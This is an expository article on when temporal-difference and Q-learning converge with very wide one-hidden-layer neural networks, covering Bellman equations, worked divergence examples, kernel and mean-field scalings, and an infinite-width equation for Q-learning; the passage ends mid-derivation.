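# Convergence theory for value learning with very wide one-hidden-layer networks: why it is studied and what it covers

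## Value learning and why it can diverge

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. Many agents do this by learning a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation, and usually store it in a neural network. Convergence theory for value learning is the study of when this estimate settles and what it settles on. The theory matters because the standard learning rules can fail badly even on easy problems. For example, the estimates can grow without bound when every true value is zero, the learner has unlimited data, and the arithmetic is exact.

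Most proofs that value learning with neural networks does not diverge concern networks with one or a few very wide hidden layers. Older results on tables and linear models, along with small examples in which learning diverges, make it easier to see how the width helps.

### States, rewards and the Q-function

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, and receives a reward $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

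The Q-function of a policy is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\,\right].$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The state-value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the same quantity averaged over the actions $\pi$ might choose in $s$.

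Everything after the first reward in that sum is itself a Q-value, discounted once. This gives the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

The right-hand side defines an operation $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ that takes any candidate function $Q$ and returns a new one, the one-step target. The true Q-function is the only function this operation leaves unchanged. The optimal Q-function, which belongs to the best possible policy, satisfies the same equation with $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ in place of $Q(s',a')$.

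### The two updates

Suppose that weights $\theta$ determine the estimate $Q_\theta$. Temporal-difference (TD) learning compares the estimate at one step with the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next, and moves the weights to close the gap:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\, Q_\theta(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the TD error. This evaluates a fixed policy. Q-learning makes the same update with $\max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a')$ in the target, and aims at the optimal Q-function. Both rules learn a guess from another guess, a practice known as bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn at every step instead of waiting to see how the whole future turns out.

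The update doesn't specify where the transitions come from. Data are on-policy if the agent follows the policy it is evaluating, so that each state appears as often as that policy visits it in the long run. These long-run frequencies are called the policy's stationary distribution. If another policy picks the actions, or a programmer sweeps evenly through all the states, the data are off-policy. Q-learning is normally off-policy, because its target assumes the agent will take the highest-valued action at the next step, while the agent still tries other actions. The difference hardly matters when the values are stored in a table, but it can determine whether learning converges when states share weights.

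### An update without a loss function

The TD update is a gradient descent step on the squared error $\tfrac12\delta^2$ with the target treated as a constant. The target actually contains $Q_\theta(s',a')$, which changes with $\theta$. TD is called a semi-gradient method because it leaves that dependence out of the derivative.

In general, the update is not the gradient of any loss, as a cycle of three states shows. Let state 1 lead to state 2, state 2 to state 3 and state 3 back to state 1, and keep the three values in a table as $\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3$. Each state supplies a third of the data. Up to the step size, the average update to $\theta_1$ is $(r_1 + \gamma\theta_2 - \theta_1)/3$, which changes with $\theta_2$ at slope $\gamma/3$. The average update to $\theta_2$ is $(r_2 + \gamma\theta_3 - \theta_2)/3$, which does not depend on $\theta_1$, so its slope in $\theta_1$ is 0.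 If both updates came from a single loss, these two slopes would be equal, because both would be the same mixed second derivative.

*Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) makes this point for linear models in general: the average update is a matrix times the distance from the solution, and that matrix need not be symmetric. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) reaches the same conclusion from the second derivatives.

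However, Ollivier (2018) proved in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* that on-policy TD is, on average, true gradient descent when the policy's chain of states is reversible, meaning that in the long run the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$ as often as from $s'$ to $s$. The result holds for any smooth approximator, including neural networks. The loss is the squared error in the values, weighted by $1-\gamma$, plus the squared error in the differences between successive values, weighted by $\gamma$. A random walk on an undirected graph is reversible, but most tasks aren't because they include many moves that can't be undone, and Ollivier calls the assumption "quite restrictive".

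Tabular TD converges on the three-state cycle even though the cycle is not reversible. So the lack of a loss function does not mean TD will diverge, but it does remove the usual reason for expecting convergence, and a different argument is needed.

### The projected Bellman equation

A model with fewer weights than states usually can't represent the true Q-function, and it usually can't represent its own one-step target either. Call the set of functions that it can represent $\mathcal{F}$. Let $\Pi_{\mathcal{F}}$ be the projection onto this set, which takes any function to the nearest member of $\mathcal{F}$. "Nearest" here means the smallest squared difference, averaged over some distribution $\mu$ of states and actions. The projected Bellman equation is then

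$$Q = \Pi_{\mathcal{F}}\,\mathcal{T}^\pi Q,$$

the form in which Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?*, state it. In words, the estimate must equal the best available fit to its own target. The average squared gap between the two sides is the mean-squared projected Bellman error, and many of the wide-network theorems are about driving this error to zero.

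The link with TD is exact for a linear model, whose estimate is $\theta^\top\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a fixed list of numbers, called features, that describes the state. The average TD update is zero when $\mathbb{E}[\delta\,\phi(s)] = 0$, meaning that the TD error is uncorrelated with every feature. This is also the condition for a least-squares fit to the target. If linear TD converges, it therefore converges to a solution of the projected equation. That solution is generally not the best approximation to the true values, and it depends on $\mu$, so different data can lead to a different solution.

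### What holds for tables and for linear features

A table has one weight per entry, so no projection is needed. Applying the Bellman operation to two different tables multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$. This holds however often each entry comes up, so tabular TD and Q-learning can both converge on off-policy data, as long as the data keep covering every state and action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

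With shared features, the largest-gap argument fails because a projection can increase the largest gap. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) solved this problem in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* by measuring distance as the squared difference averaged over the stationary distribution of the evaluated policy. Replacing a function's value at each state with its expected value at the next state can't make the function larger in this measure, because averaging can't increase the mean square and the next state has the same distribution as the current one. The Bellman operation also multiplies by $\gamma$, so it brings any two functions closer by at least that factor. A projection that uses the same weighting can't increase the distance between them, so the two operations together are a contraction with exactly one fixed point $\theta^*$.

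From this Tsitsiklis and Van Roy derived an inequality for the average TD update $\bar g(\theta)$, which in the notation of Liu and Olshevsky reads

$$\bar g(\theta)^\top(\theta^* - \theta) \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,\lVert V_{\theta^*} - V_\theta \rVert_\mu^2 .$$

The average step always has a component towards the solution, even though it is not the gradient of any function. Liu and Olshevsky explain the inequality by showing that the update shares its symmetric part with the gradient of a convex quadratic. This quadratic combines the same two kinds of error as Ollivier's loss, but measured from $\theta^*$ instead of the true values. Only the symmetric part affects progress towards $\theta^*$, so a convergence proof for gradient descent applies with almost no changes.

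The resulting theorem requires a chain with a unique stationary distribution that gives every state positive probability, linearly independent features, and step sizes whose sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. Infinite state spaces require some further technical conditions. TD then converges with probability one to the solution of the projected Bellman equation. Its error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the best linear fit, a factor of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A tighter bound, credited in a footnote to V. Papavassiliou, gives a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ for this version of TD, or about 7 at the same discount. Both bounds are relative to the best linear fit, so if no combination of the features comes close to the true values, TD still converges, but to a poor approximation.

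### Two states, one weight

The smallest example of divergence has one weight $w$ and two states, with estimated values $w$ and $2w$. State 1 always leads to state 2. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero and $w = 0$ gives them exactly.

Suppose the data contain only the transition from state 1 to state 2. The TD error is $\gamma\cdot 2w - w = (2\gamma-1)w$, and the derivative of the estimate at state 1 is 1, so each update gives

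$$w \leftarrow \bigl(1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1)\bigr)\,w .$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08. If $w$ starts at 10, the estimate at state 1 is 10 and the target is 18, so the first update raises $w$ to 10.8. This also raises the estimate at state 2, so the target rises to 19.44 and the gap widens from 8 to 8.64. After 100 updates, $w$ is about 2,200 times its starting value. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and $w$ grows for any $\gamma$ above one half.

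If state 2 loops back to itself and we sample that transition instead, the TD error is $2\gamma w - 2w$ and the derivative is 2. The update multiplies $w$ by $1 - 4\eta(1-\gamma) = 0.96$, so $w$ shrinks towards the right answer.

If a fraction $p$ of the updates come from state 1 and the rest from state 2, the average change in $w$ per update is $\eta w(1.2p - 0.4)$ at this discount. The estimate grows if more than a third of the updates come from state 1. An agent following the actual transitions would pass through state 1 once and then stay in state 2, so on-policy data would push $w$ down.

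That version is slightly degenerate, since the agent never returns to state 1. Let state 2 send it back with probability $\varepsilon$, and the average on-policy change works out as

$$-\,\eta\, w\,\frac{4(1-\gamma) + \varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon},$$

which pulls $w$ towards zero for every $\gamma < 1$. This is true even at $\varepsilon = 1$, where half the data come from state 1. Each visit to state 2 then has a target of only $\gamma w$, which pulls the estimate of $2w$ down hard enough to outweigh the push from state 1. On-policy, an inflated value at state 2 has to face what comes after state 2. Off-policy sampling can skip that transition every time.

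Either of two changes to the learner would also prevent divergence in this example. If the learner stored values in a table, updates at state 1 would move its value to $\gamma$ times that of state 2 and stop there, because the value of state 2 would no longer change in response. True gradient descent on the squared TD error would multiply $w$ by $1 - \eta(2\gamma-1)^2 = 0.936$ at each update, because it accounts for the target's dependence on $w$.

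### Baird's star and the three-state spiral

The two-state calculation, with only one transition in the data, is only part of a problem. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) is the standard reference for a complete one. The textbook version has seven states and two actions. The first action leads to one of six outer states at random, and the second leads to the seventh state. The policy under evaluation always picks the second action. The behaviour policy, which collects the data, picks the first action six times out of seven and so visits all the states equally often. Rewards are zero and $\gamma = 0.99$. The model is linear with eight weights. Outer state $i$ has value $2w_i + w_8$, and the seventh state has value $w_7 + 2w_8$.

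These features can represent any value function on the seven states, so a poor fit can't explain the divergence. The weights still go to infinity for any positive step size, even if exact expected updates replace the random samples. The cause is the same as in the two-state example. When $w_8$ rises by 1, each outer state's value rises by 1 and its target by 1.98, and outer states make up six-sevenths of the data. Learning converges if updates follow the evaluated policy's own distribution, which is concentrated on the seventh state.

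Divergence also occurs outside this construction. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that, for any sampling distribution other than the stationary one, there is a chain and a linear model on which TD diverges. So no mismatch between the two distributions, however small, is safe for all problems, though a mismatch need not cause divergence.

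The dangerous combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data is usually called the deadly triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that deep Q-learning has all three, since it trains a neural network on Bellman targets using replayed experience that may not match the current policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lists GTD2 and TDC as repairs for linear function approximation. Both change the update so that it descends the projected Bellman error, but they need a second set of weights that learns at a different speed, and deep agents mostly don't use these methods.

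TD can diverge even when the data are on-policy. The 1997 paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also contains an example with three states, zero rewards and a nonlinear model with a single weight. As the weight increases, the three estimated values trace a spiral away from the origin, where the true values lie. The Bellman operation moves a point on the spiral closer to the origin but also rotates it. The point on the spiral nearest to the resulting target is further out than the starting point, so TD moves outward along the spiral, and both the weight and the values diverge.

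Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called this model "somewhat contrived" and left open whether a neural network could behave the same way. The spiral shows that smoothness and on-policy data are not enough to prove convergence. Their caution is fair, though, because the example gives little evidence of how often an ordinary network would diverge.

All of this concerns a fixed policy. An agent that acts on its own estimates changes its policy as it learns, and the 1997 theorem does not cover that case unless the policy eventually settles. Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that the weights of SARSA(0), an on-policy relative of Q-learning, stay within a bounded region, though they may oscillate forever. No such guarantee holds for general smooth approximators. *The divergence of reinforcement learning algorithms with value iteration and function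 approximation* constructs a simple test problem on which many algorithms diverge under a greedy policy, one that always takes the highest-valued action.

### What a neural network adds

Training a neural network changes the features as well as the weights on them, so the argument for linear TD, where the features stay fixed, no longer applies directly. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, name three obstacles that a proof for networks has to overcome.

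One problem is bias in the updates, which is already present in the linear case. The Bellman error at a state is an average over possible next states, and the loss squares that average, but an agent normally sees only one next state. Suppose the current estimate is 1 and the target is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The estimate is exactly right and the Bellman error is zero, yet the squared TD error is 1 on every sample. Minimising that sampled error by gradient descent would penalise randomness in the environment as well as mistakes in the estimate. Removing the bias would require two independent next states from the same starting state. TD needs only one, but it follows a semi-gradient.

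Nonconvexity is an obstacle here, as in the rest of deep learning. The projected Bellman error of a linear model is convex in its weights, but for a network it can have local optima and saddle points, so even an algorithm with access to the exact gradient might stop at a bad solution.

The remaining obstacle is divergence, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the interaction between the biased updates and the nonlinear model. Divergence is worse than stopping at a bad solution because the weights may never stop changing. Standard optimisation theory is of little help, since it relies on a loss that decreases. Researchers proving convergence for wide networks instead look for conditions under which a network trains almost like a linear model, with a fixed kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs) in place of the fixed features.

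## Why theorists choose one very wide hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer passes its input $x$, which for a Q-function describes a state and an action, through $m$ nonlinear units and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \alpha(m)\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x).$$

Unit $i$ has input weights $w_i$ and an output weight $a_i$. The function $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinearity such as the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, and $\alpha(m)$ is a scale factor that depends only on the width $m$. Some papers call this a two-layer network because they count layers of weights instead of hidden layers.

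### A network as an average over its units

Set $\alpha(m) = 1/m$ for now, so that the output is the average of $a_i\sigma(w_i^\top x)$ over the units. Swapping two units changes nothing. The output therefore depends only on the distribution $\rho$ of the weights across units, and we can write it as

$$f(x) = \int a\,\sigma(w^\top x)\,\rho(da,dw).$$

In a network with $m$ hidden units, $\rho$ consists of $m$ points, while in an infinitely wide network it can be any distribution. If we draw the weights of $m$ units independently from some $\rho$, the network's output is close to the integral by the law of large numbers, with an error of order $1/\sqrt m$.

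This formula is linear in $\rho$, although the network is nonlinear in its weights. Take a one-dimensional input and output weights of 1. A ReLU unit with $w=1$ outputs $\max(0,x)$ and one with $w=-1$ outputs $\max(0,-x)$. Averaging the two weights gives $w=0$, which makes the output zero everywhere. Mixing the two distributions, so that half the units have $w=1$ and half have $w=-1$, gives $|x|/2$, the average of the two outputs.

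The squared error is convex in the network's output, so it is also convex in $\rho$. Describing the network by $\rho$ therefore turns supervised learning, where the network fits fixed labels, from a nonconvex problem into a convex one. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) showed that, under mild conditions, the lowest error a network with $m$ hidden units can reach is within a constant times $1/m$ of the lowest error over all distributions.

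### Rich enough to contain good value functions

A wide network can also approximate almost any function, a known result called universal approximation. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) give a short proof in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*. They measure error by the mean squared difference over the data and assume that no nonzero function is uncorrelated with every possible unit. If wide networks could not approximate some function, a standard theorem would give a nonzero function uncorrelated with everything the networks can represent, including each single unit, which contradicts the assumption.

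On-policy linear TD solves the projected Bellman equation, and its solution's error is at most a fixed multiple of the best fit's error. If the best fit becomes nearly perfect, the solution does too.

Universal approximation doesn't show how many units a task needs or whether training will find the right weights. It also constrains the network only where there are data. It doesn't prevent divergence either, since value learning can diverge on Baird's star even though the features there can represent the true values.

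### Two scalings

Training moves the weights, and the scale factor determines how far. Theorists mostly use $1/\sqrt m$ or $1/m$.

When the network's output is scaled by $1/\sqrt m$, its derivative with respect to any one weight is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so gradient steps of ordinary size move each weight by about that much. Each move changes the output by about $1/m$, the product of the derivative and the move, and $m$ such changes in a common direction add up to order one. The second-order effect, which reflects changes in the features themselves, is of order $1/\sqrt m \cdot (1/\sqrt m)^2 = m^{-3/2}$ per unit, or only $1/\sqrt m$ summed over all $m$ units.

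Each weight starts at order one and moves by about 0.1 at width $m=100$, 0.01 at $m=10{,}000$ and 0.001 at $m=1{,}000{,}000$. The second-order effect is the same size, up to constants, so a very wide network behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights. This expansion is a linear model whose fixed random features are the derivatives of the output at initialisation.

When the output is scaled by $1/m$, the derivatives are of order $1/m$, and theorists multiply the step size by $m$ to compensate. Each weight then moves by order one, and each of the $m$ units changes the output by order $1/m$, so the total change is again of order one. The second-order effect now adds up to order one as well, so the first-order Taylor expansion fails at every width and the features can change.

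| | Output scale $1/\sqrt m$ | Output scale $1/m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | random, of order one | close to zero, of order $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Step size as $m$ grows | constant | proportional to $m$ |
| Movement of each weight | of order $1/\sqrt m$ | of order one |
| Features | stay as initialised | can change |
| Limit as $m \to \infty$ | linear model with a fixed kernel | equation for the weight distribution |
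| Usual names | kernel, NTK or lazy regime | mean-field, rich or feature-learning regime |

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, warn that mean-field scaling is not the same as the mean-field approximation they develop, which comes from statistical physics.

The lazy behaviour comes from the scale more than from the width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compared how fast a network's derivatives change with how fast its loss falls. When units start with outputs that average to zero, they bounded this ratio by a constant times

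$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{m\,\alpha(m)}.$$

As the network widens, both terms vanish when $\alpha = 1/\sqrt m$, but the second term stays at 1 when $\alpha = 1/m$. Every scale factor that shrinks more slowly than $1/m$ leads to the lazy regime, so $1/m$ is the borderline case.

Multiplying the output by a large constant makes even a modest network lazy, provided the output starts near zero. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which 200 ReLU units learn a target made of three such units. With a multiplier of 0.1 on the averaged output, the weights grew and clustered around the target's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, they barely moved, even though the loss fell. Chizat and colleagues found that image-recognition networks performed worse as they became lazy, and concluded that lazy training probably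 doesn't explain the success of deep learning. This is a reason to be cautious about guarantees that hold only in the kernel regime.

### The tangent kernel

Suppose a network takes a small gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce an error $\delta$ at input $x'$. To first order, its output at another input $x$ changes by $\eta\,\delta\,K(x,x')$, where

$$K(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}$$

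and the sum runs over all the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this function its name. It measures how far learning at one input spills over to another. In a table there is no spillover, and $K$ is zero for any two different entries.

For a one-hidden-layer network with output scale $1/\sqrt m$, the kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\Bigl[\sigma(w_i^\top x)\,\sigma(w_i^\top x') + a_i^2\,\sigma'(w_i^\top x)\,\sigma'(w_i^\top x')\,x^\top x'\Bigr].$$

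The first term comes from training the output weights and the second from training the input weights. Their sum, like the network output at scale $1/m$, is an average over independent random units, so at large $m$ it is nearly the same for every random initialisation. It also stays nearly constant during training, because each unit moves by only $1/\sqrt m$. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) reaches both conclusions from similar rough estimates for one hidden layer before turning to deeper networks.

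The features are "fixed" only in the sense that each unit barely changes when the network is very wide. If $m$ units each shift by $1/\sqrt m$, the square root of the summed squares is still of order one. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) reports experiments in which the change in each hidden unit vanished with width, but the size of the combined change did not.

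Ordinary software departs slightly from the kernel scaling because standard initialisation puts the factor $1/\sqrt m$ into the starting values of the output weights instead of in front of the sum. The function at the start is the same, but the derivatives with respect to the output weights are $\sqrt m$ times larger. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) shows that the kernel then diverges as the network widens, so the step size must shrink roughly as $1/m$. In an example from Jacot and colleagues, a step size of 1.0 under the kernel scaling behaves much like 0.01 in a conventional network of width 100. An experiment that widens an agent's network without changing its step size therefore doesn't match the conditions of the theorems.

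### The supervised results of 2018

Between April and June 2018, four papers worked out these two limits for supervised learning. Their results prompted later attempts to do the same for TD and Q-learning.

Under the kernel scaling, Jacot and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel converges to a fixed function as the hidden layers widen, and that this limit holds throughout any finite training period in which the total training signal stays bounded. For least-squares regression, the error then splits into independent components, one for each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the kernel on the training data, and each component shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. If every eigenvalue is positive, the network eventually fits the training data exactly.

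Jacot and colleagues' proof that the kernel stays constant requires a twice-differentiable nonlinearity, which rules out the ReLU, though they doubted that this smoothness was necessary. They also proved that the kernel's eigenvalues are positive when the inputs lie on a sphere and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial. According to *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (2019), their argument widens the layers one after another, and Arora and colleagues extended the result to unlimited training time for squared error in 2019. Such a limit theorem doesn't give the width at which the approximation becomes good.

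Mei and colleagues treated the $1/m$ scaling. They showed that stochastic gradient descent, which trains on randomly drawn examples, closely follows a partial differential equation for the weight distribution. Writing $u = (a,w)$ for the weights of one unit, and leaving out the factor that sets the speed, the equation is

$$\partial_t \rho_t = \nabla_u\cdot\bigl(\rho_t\,\nabla_u\Psi(u;\rho_t)\bigr), \qquad \Psi(u;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_\rho(x) - y)\,a\,\sigma(w^\top x)\bigr].$$

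Here $y$ is the label and $\Psi$ is the average product of the network's current error and the output of a unit with weights $u$. Adding units with weights where $\Psi$ is negative would reduce the loss. Each unit's weights move in a direction that lowers $\Psi$. This function changes as the units move, but the loss never rises.

Training can fail to reach the minimum even when the problem is convex and the loss never rises, because units have to move continuously. Mei and colleagues compare them to the particles of a gas, which cannot jump. The distribution of units can get stuck where no small move lowers the loss, although placing units elsewhere would. Mei and colleagues built such a case from a classification problem in 320 dimensions, with 800 units and a nonlinearity that dips before it rises. Training ended with either a small error or a large one, depending on the scale of the initial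 weights.

To prove convergence in general, Mei and colleagues added random noise to every update and a penalty on large weights. They assumed bounded nonlinearities and labels, and used each training example only once. The training time in their theorem doesn't depend on $m$, but it can grow exponentially with the number of weights per unit. Their bound on the gap between the finite network and the limit grows exponentially with training time. Later work removed the dependence on dimension from the bounds on this gap, according to *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input* (2024).

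*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) proves that, even without the noise, if the weight distribution converges, it converges to a global minimum of the loss. The proof requires a convex loss, an initial distribution that covers every direction a unit can point, and units whose output scales with their weights.

Under these conditions, gradient descent cannot settle at a suboptimal distribution of units. At any such distribution, adding units in some direction would reduce the loss. The initial distribution covers all directions, so some units already lie close to that one. Gradient descent keeps increasing their contribution, so the distribution has not settled. Infinite width is necessary because only an infinitely wide network can cover every direction.

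The result gives neither a convergence rate nor a sufficient width, and Chizat and Bach could not prove that the distribution always converges. In one of their small experiments, the target was made of four ReLU units. A network with five units failed, but networks with 10 and 100 succeeded, so easy problems may not need infinite width.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden reached a similar conclusion about global minima, again on the condition that the distribution settles. They also estimated that the output of an $m$-unit network fluctuates around the infinite-width limit by about $1/\sqrt m$, and that under further conditions this deviation shrinks to order $1/m$ late in training. Their numerical tests, on an energy function from physics with up to 25 dimensions, agreed with this scaling. They used formal asymptotic arguments and left full proofs for later.

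### Why a single layer

A weight distribution can describe a one-hidden-layer network because the units affect one another only through the final output. This is no longer true with a second hidden layer. Suppose each second-layer unit receives the $1/m$-scaled sum of $m$ first-layer outputs, each multiplied by a random weight with mean zero. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the incoming signal is of order $1/\sqrt m$ and vanishes as the network widens. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) reports that plain mean-field scaling degenerates this way in deep networks, with vanishing signals or gradients.

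Later scalings avoid the problem. The best known is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, which sets the initial weights and step sizes layer by layer so that features change by order one at any depth. St-Arnaud and colleagues note that μP is equivalent to the mean-field regime for networks with one hidden layer.

Fewer convergence proofs exist for these scalings. Yao and colleagues trace the difficulty to backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients. It uses every weight matrix twice, once to pass features forward and once, transposed, to pass gradients back, so features and gradients become correlated. This correlation becomes negligible in the kernel regime as the network widens, but it can persist even at infinite width when features change during training. Yao and colleagues did prove that a class of very deep networks follows a limiting equation during training,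 but this result doesn't show that training reaches a good solution.

The units in a wide layer can themselves be small deep networks. The analysis by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden also covers an average over many such networks, each of fixed size, because they are interchangeable in the same way as single units.

The kernel regime doesn't require a single hidden layer. The theorems of Jacot and colleagues hold at any depth. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that very wide deep networks also follow their Taylor expansion, and found that the two agree closely at practical widths. Kernel-regime guarantees that assume one hidden layer often do so for convenience, and a longer proof might cover deeper networks. The assumption is much harder to drop in the mean-field regime.

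### Why the supervised proofs do not carry over

All four papers work with a loss that falls during training. In the mean-field case without added noise, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden derive the rate, which in the notation above is

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\int \lVert\nabla_u\Psi(u;\rho_t)\rVert^2\,\rho_t(du),$$

where $E$ is half the mean squared error. Jacot and colleagues have a matching formula for the kernel regime. Both depend on the labels staying fixed. In TD the target takes the place of the label, and it moves with the weights. An equation for $\rho$ still exists, but as with the three-state cycle, its right-hand side is in general not the gradient of any energy.

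The data also differ, because Mei and colleagues draw each example independently from a fixed distribution, while an agent's successive states depend on one another and on its policy.

Part of the kernel theory does survive. The proof that the tangent kernel stays constant covers any training signal, gradient or not, whose total size stays bounded as the network widens. In regression this is automatic, because the errors shrink. In TD the errors can grow, so the bound needs its own argument. Once the kernel is fixed, the estimates follow

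$$\frac{d}{dt}Q(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[K(x,x')\,\delta(x')\bigr],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data and $\delta(x')$ is now the average TD error at $x'$. For regression, a kernel with only positive eigenvalues is enough to guarantee convergence. For TD it isn't.

The two-state example from the previous section shows why, since it can occur in a network of any width. Suppose the input is a vector $x$ for state 1 and $2x$ for state 2, and the network uses ReLU units without bias terms. Because $\max(0,2z) = 2\max(0,z)$, the network always values state 2 at twice state 1, so it diverges on the same data as the single weight did.

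That network cannot give the two states independent values. In suitable units, its kernel has $K(1,1)=1$, $K(1,2)=2$ and $K(2,2)=4$, so one eigenvalue is zero. Raising $K(2,2)$ to 5 makes both eigenvalues positive, and regression with this kernel could then fit any pair of values. But the extra flexibility hardly helps prevent divergence. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with state 2 looping back to itself, learning diverges once more than $5/13$ of updates, or about 38%, come from state 1, compared with a third before.

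With on-policy data, TD with a fixed kernel converges under the usual conditions of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem, because it is linear TD. A proof for a real network in the kernel regime can build on this result if it also bounds the difference between the network and its linear approximation. In the mean-field regime, the kernel changes along with $\rho$, so the linear theorem does not apply and a proof must use another quantity that shrinks during training.

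## The infinite-width equation for Q-learning

In *Asymptotics of Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks*, first posted in 2019, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2021) worked out what the kernel regime implies for Q-learning. As the hidden layer widens, the network's values come to follow a system of differential equations, one for each state-action pair. The system's only equilibrium is the optimal Q-function, but they could prove convergence to it only for small discount factors or for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

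### One update of a wide network

Let $x = (s,a)$ be the vector that describes a state and an action together. The network is

$$Q(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m c_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x),$$

with output weights $c_i$, since $a$ now stands for an action. The step size is $\eta/m$ for a fixed number $\eta$. (The paper writes $N$ for the width and $\alpha$ for $\eta$.) At update $k$ the agent is at the pair $x_k$ and finds a TD error $\delta_k$, with the highest-valued next action in the target.

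The semi-gradient update then changes the weights of unit $i$ by

$$\Delta c_i = \frac{\eta}{m^{3/2}}\,\delta_k\,\sigma(w_i^\top x_k), \qquad \Delta w_i = \frac{\eta}{m^{3/2}}\,\delta_k\,c_i\,\sigma'(w_i^\top x_k)\,x_k .$$

One factor of $1/m$ comes from the step size and a factor of $1/\sqrt m$ from the output scale. To find the effect on some other pair $x$, expand the network's output to first order in these changes and add up the units:

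$$\Delta Q(x) = \frac{\eta}{m}\,A_k(x,x_k)\,\delta_k + O(m^{-3/2}).$$

This $A_k$ is the tangent kernel from the previous section, evaluated at the current weights. The letter changes from $K$ to $A$ because $K$ now denotes the number of actions.

The kernel regime normally allows a constant step size, but here the step size shrinks with width because the agent learns from one transition at a time. With a constant step size, a single noisy transition would change the values by order one at any width. With a step size of $\eta/m$, a change that large takes about $m$ updates, over which the noise averages out. The natural measure of training time is therefore $t = k/m$.

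### From updates to an equation

Each update moves a weight by about $m^{-3/2}$, so over $m$ updates the weight moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, as usual in the kernel regime. The kernel therefore stays close to its infinite-width limit $A(x,x')$. The neglected terms add up to at most order $1/\sqrt m$.

The randomness of the transitions still has to be handled. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos divide the training period into short blocks of length $\Delta$. Within a block the values change by only about $\Delta$, but the agent makes $m\Delta$ updates, which goes to infinity with $m$. The agent therefore visits each pair $x'$ in its long-run proportion $\mu(x')$ while the values barely change. Replacing the sampled transitions with their long-run average introduces an error proportional to $\Delta$, and $\Delta$ can be as small as we like.

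In the limit, the values satisfy

$$\frac{d}{dt}Q_t(x) = \eta\sum_{x'}\mu(x')\,A(x,x')\Bigl[r(x') + \gamma\sum_{s''}p(s''\mid x')\max_{a''}Q_t(s'',a'') - Q_t(x')\Bigr].$$

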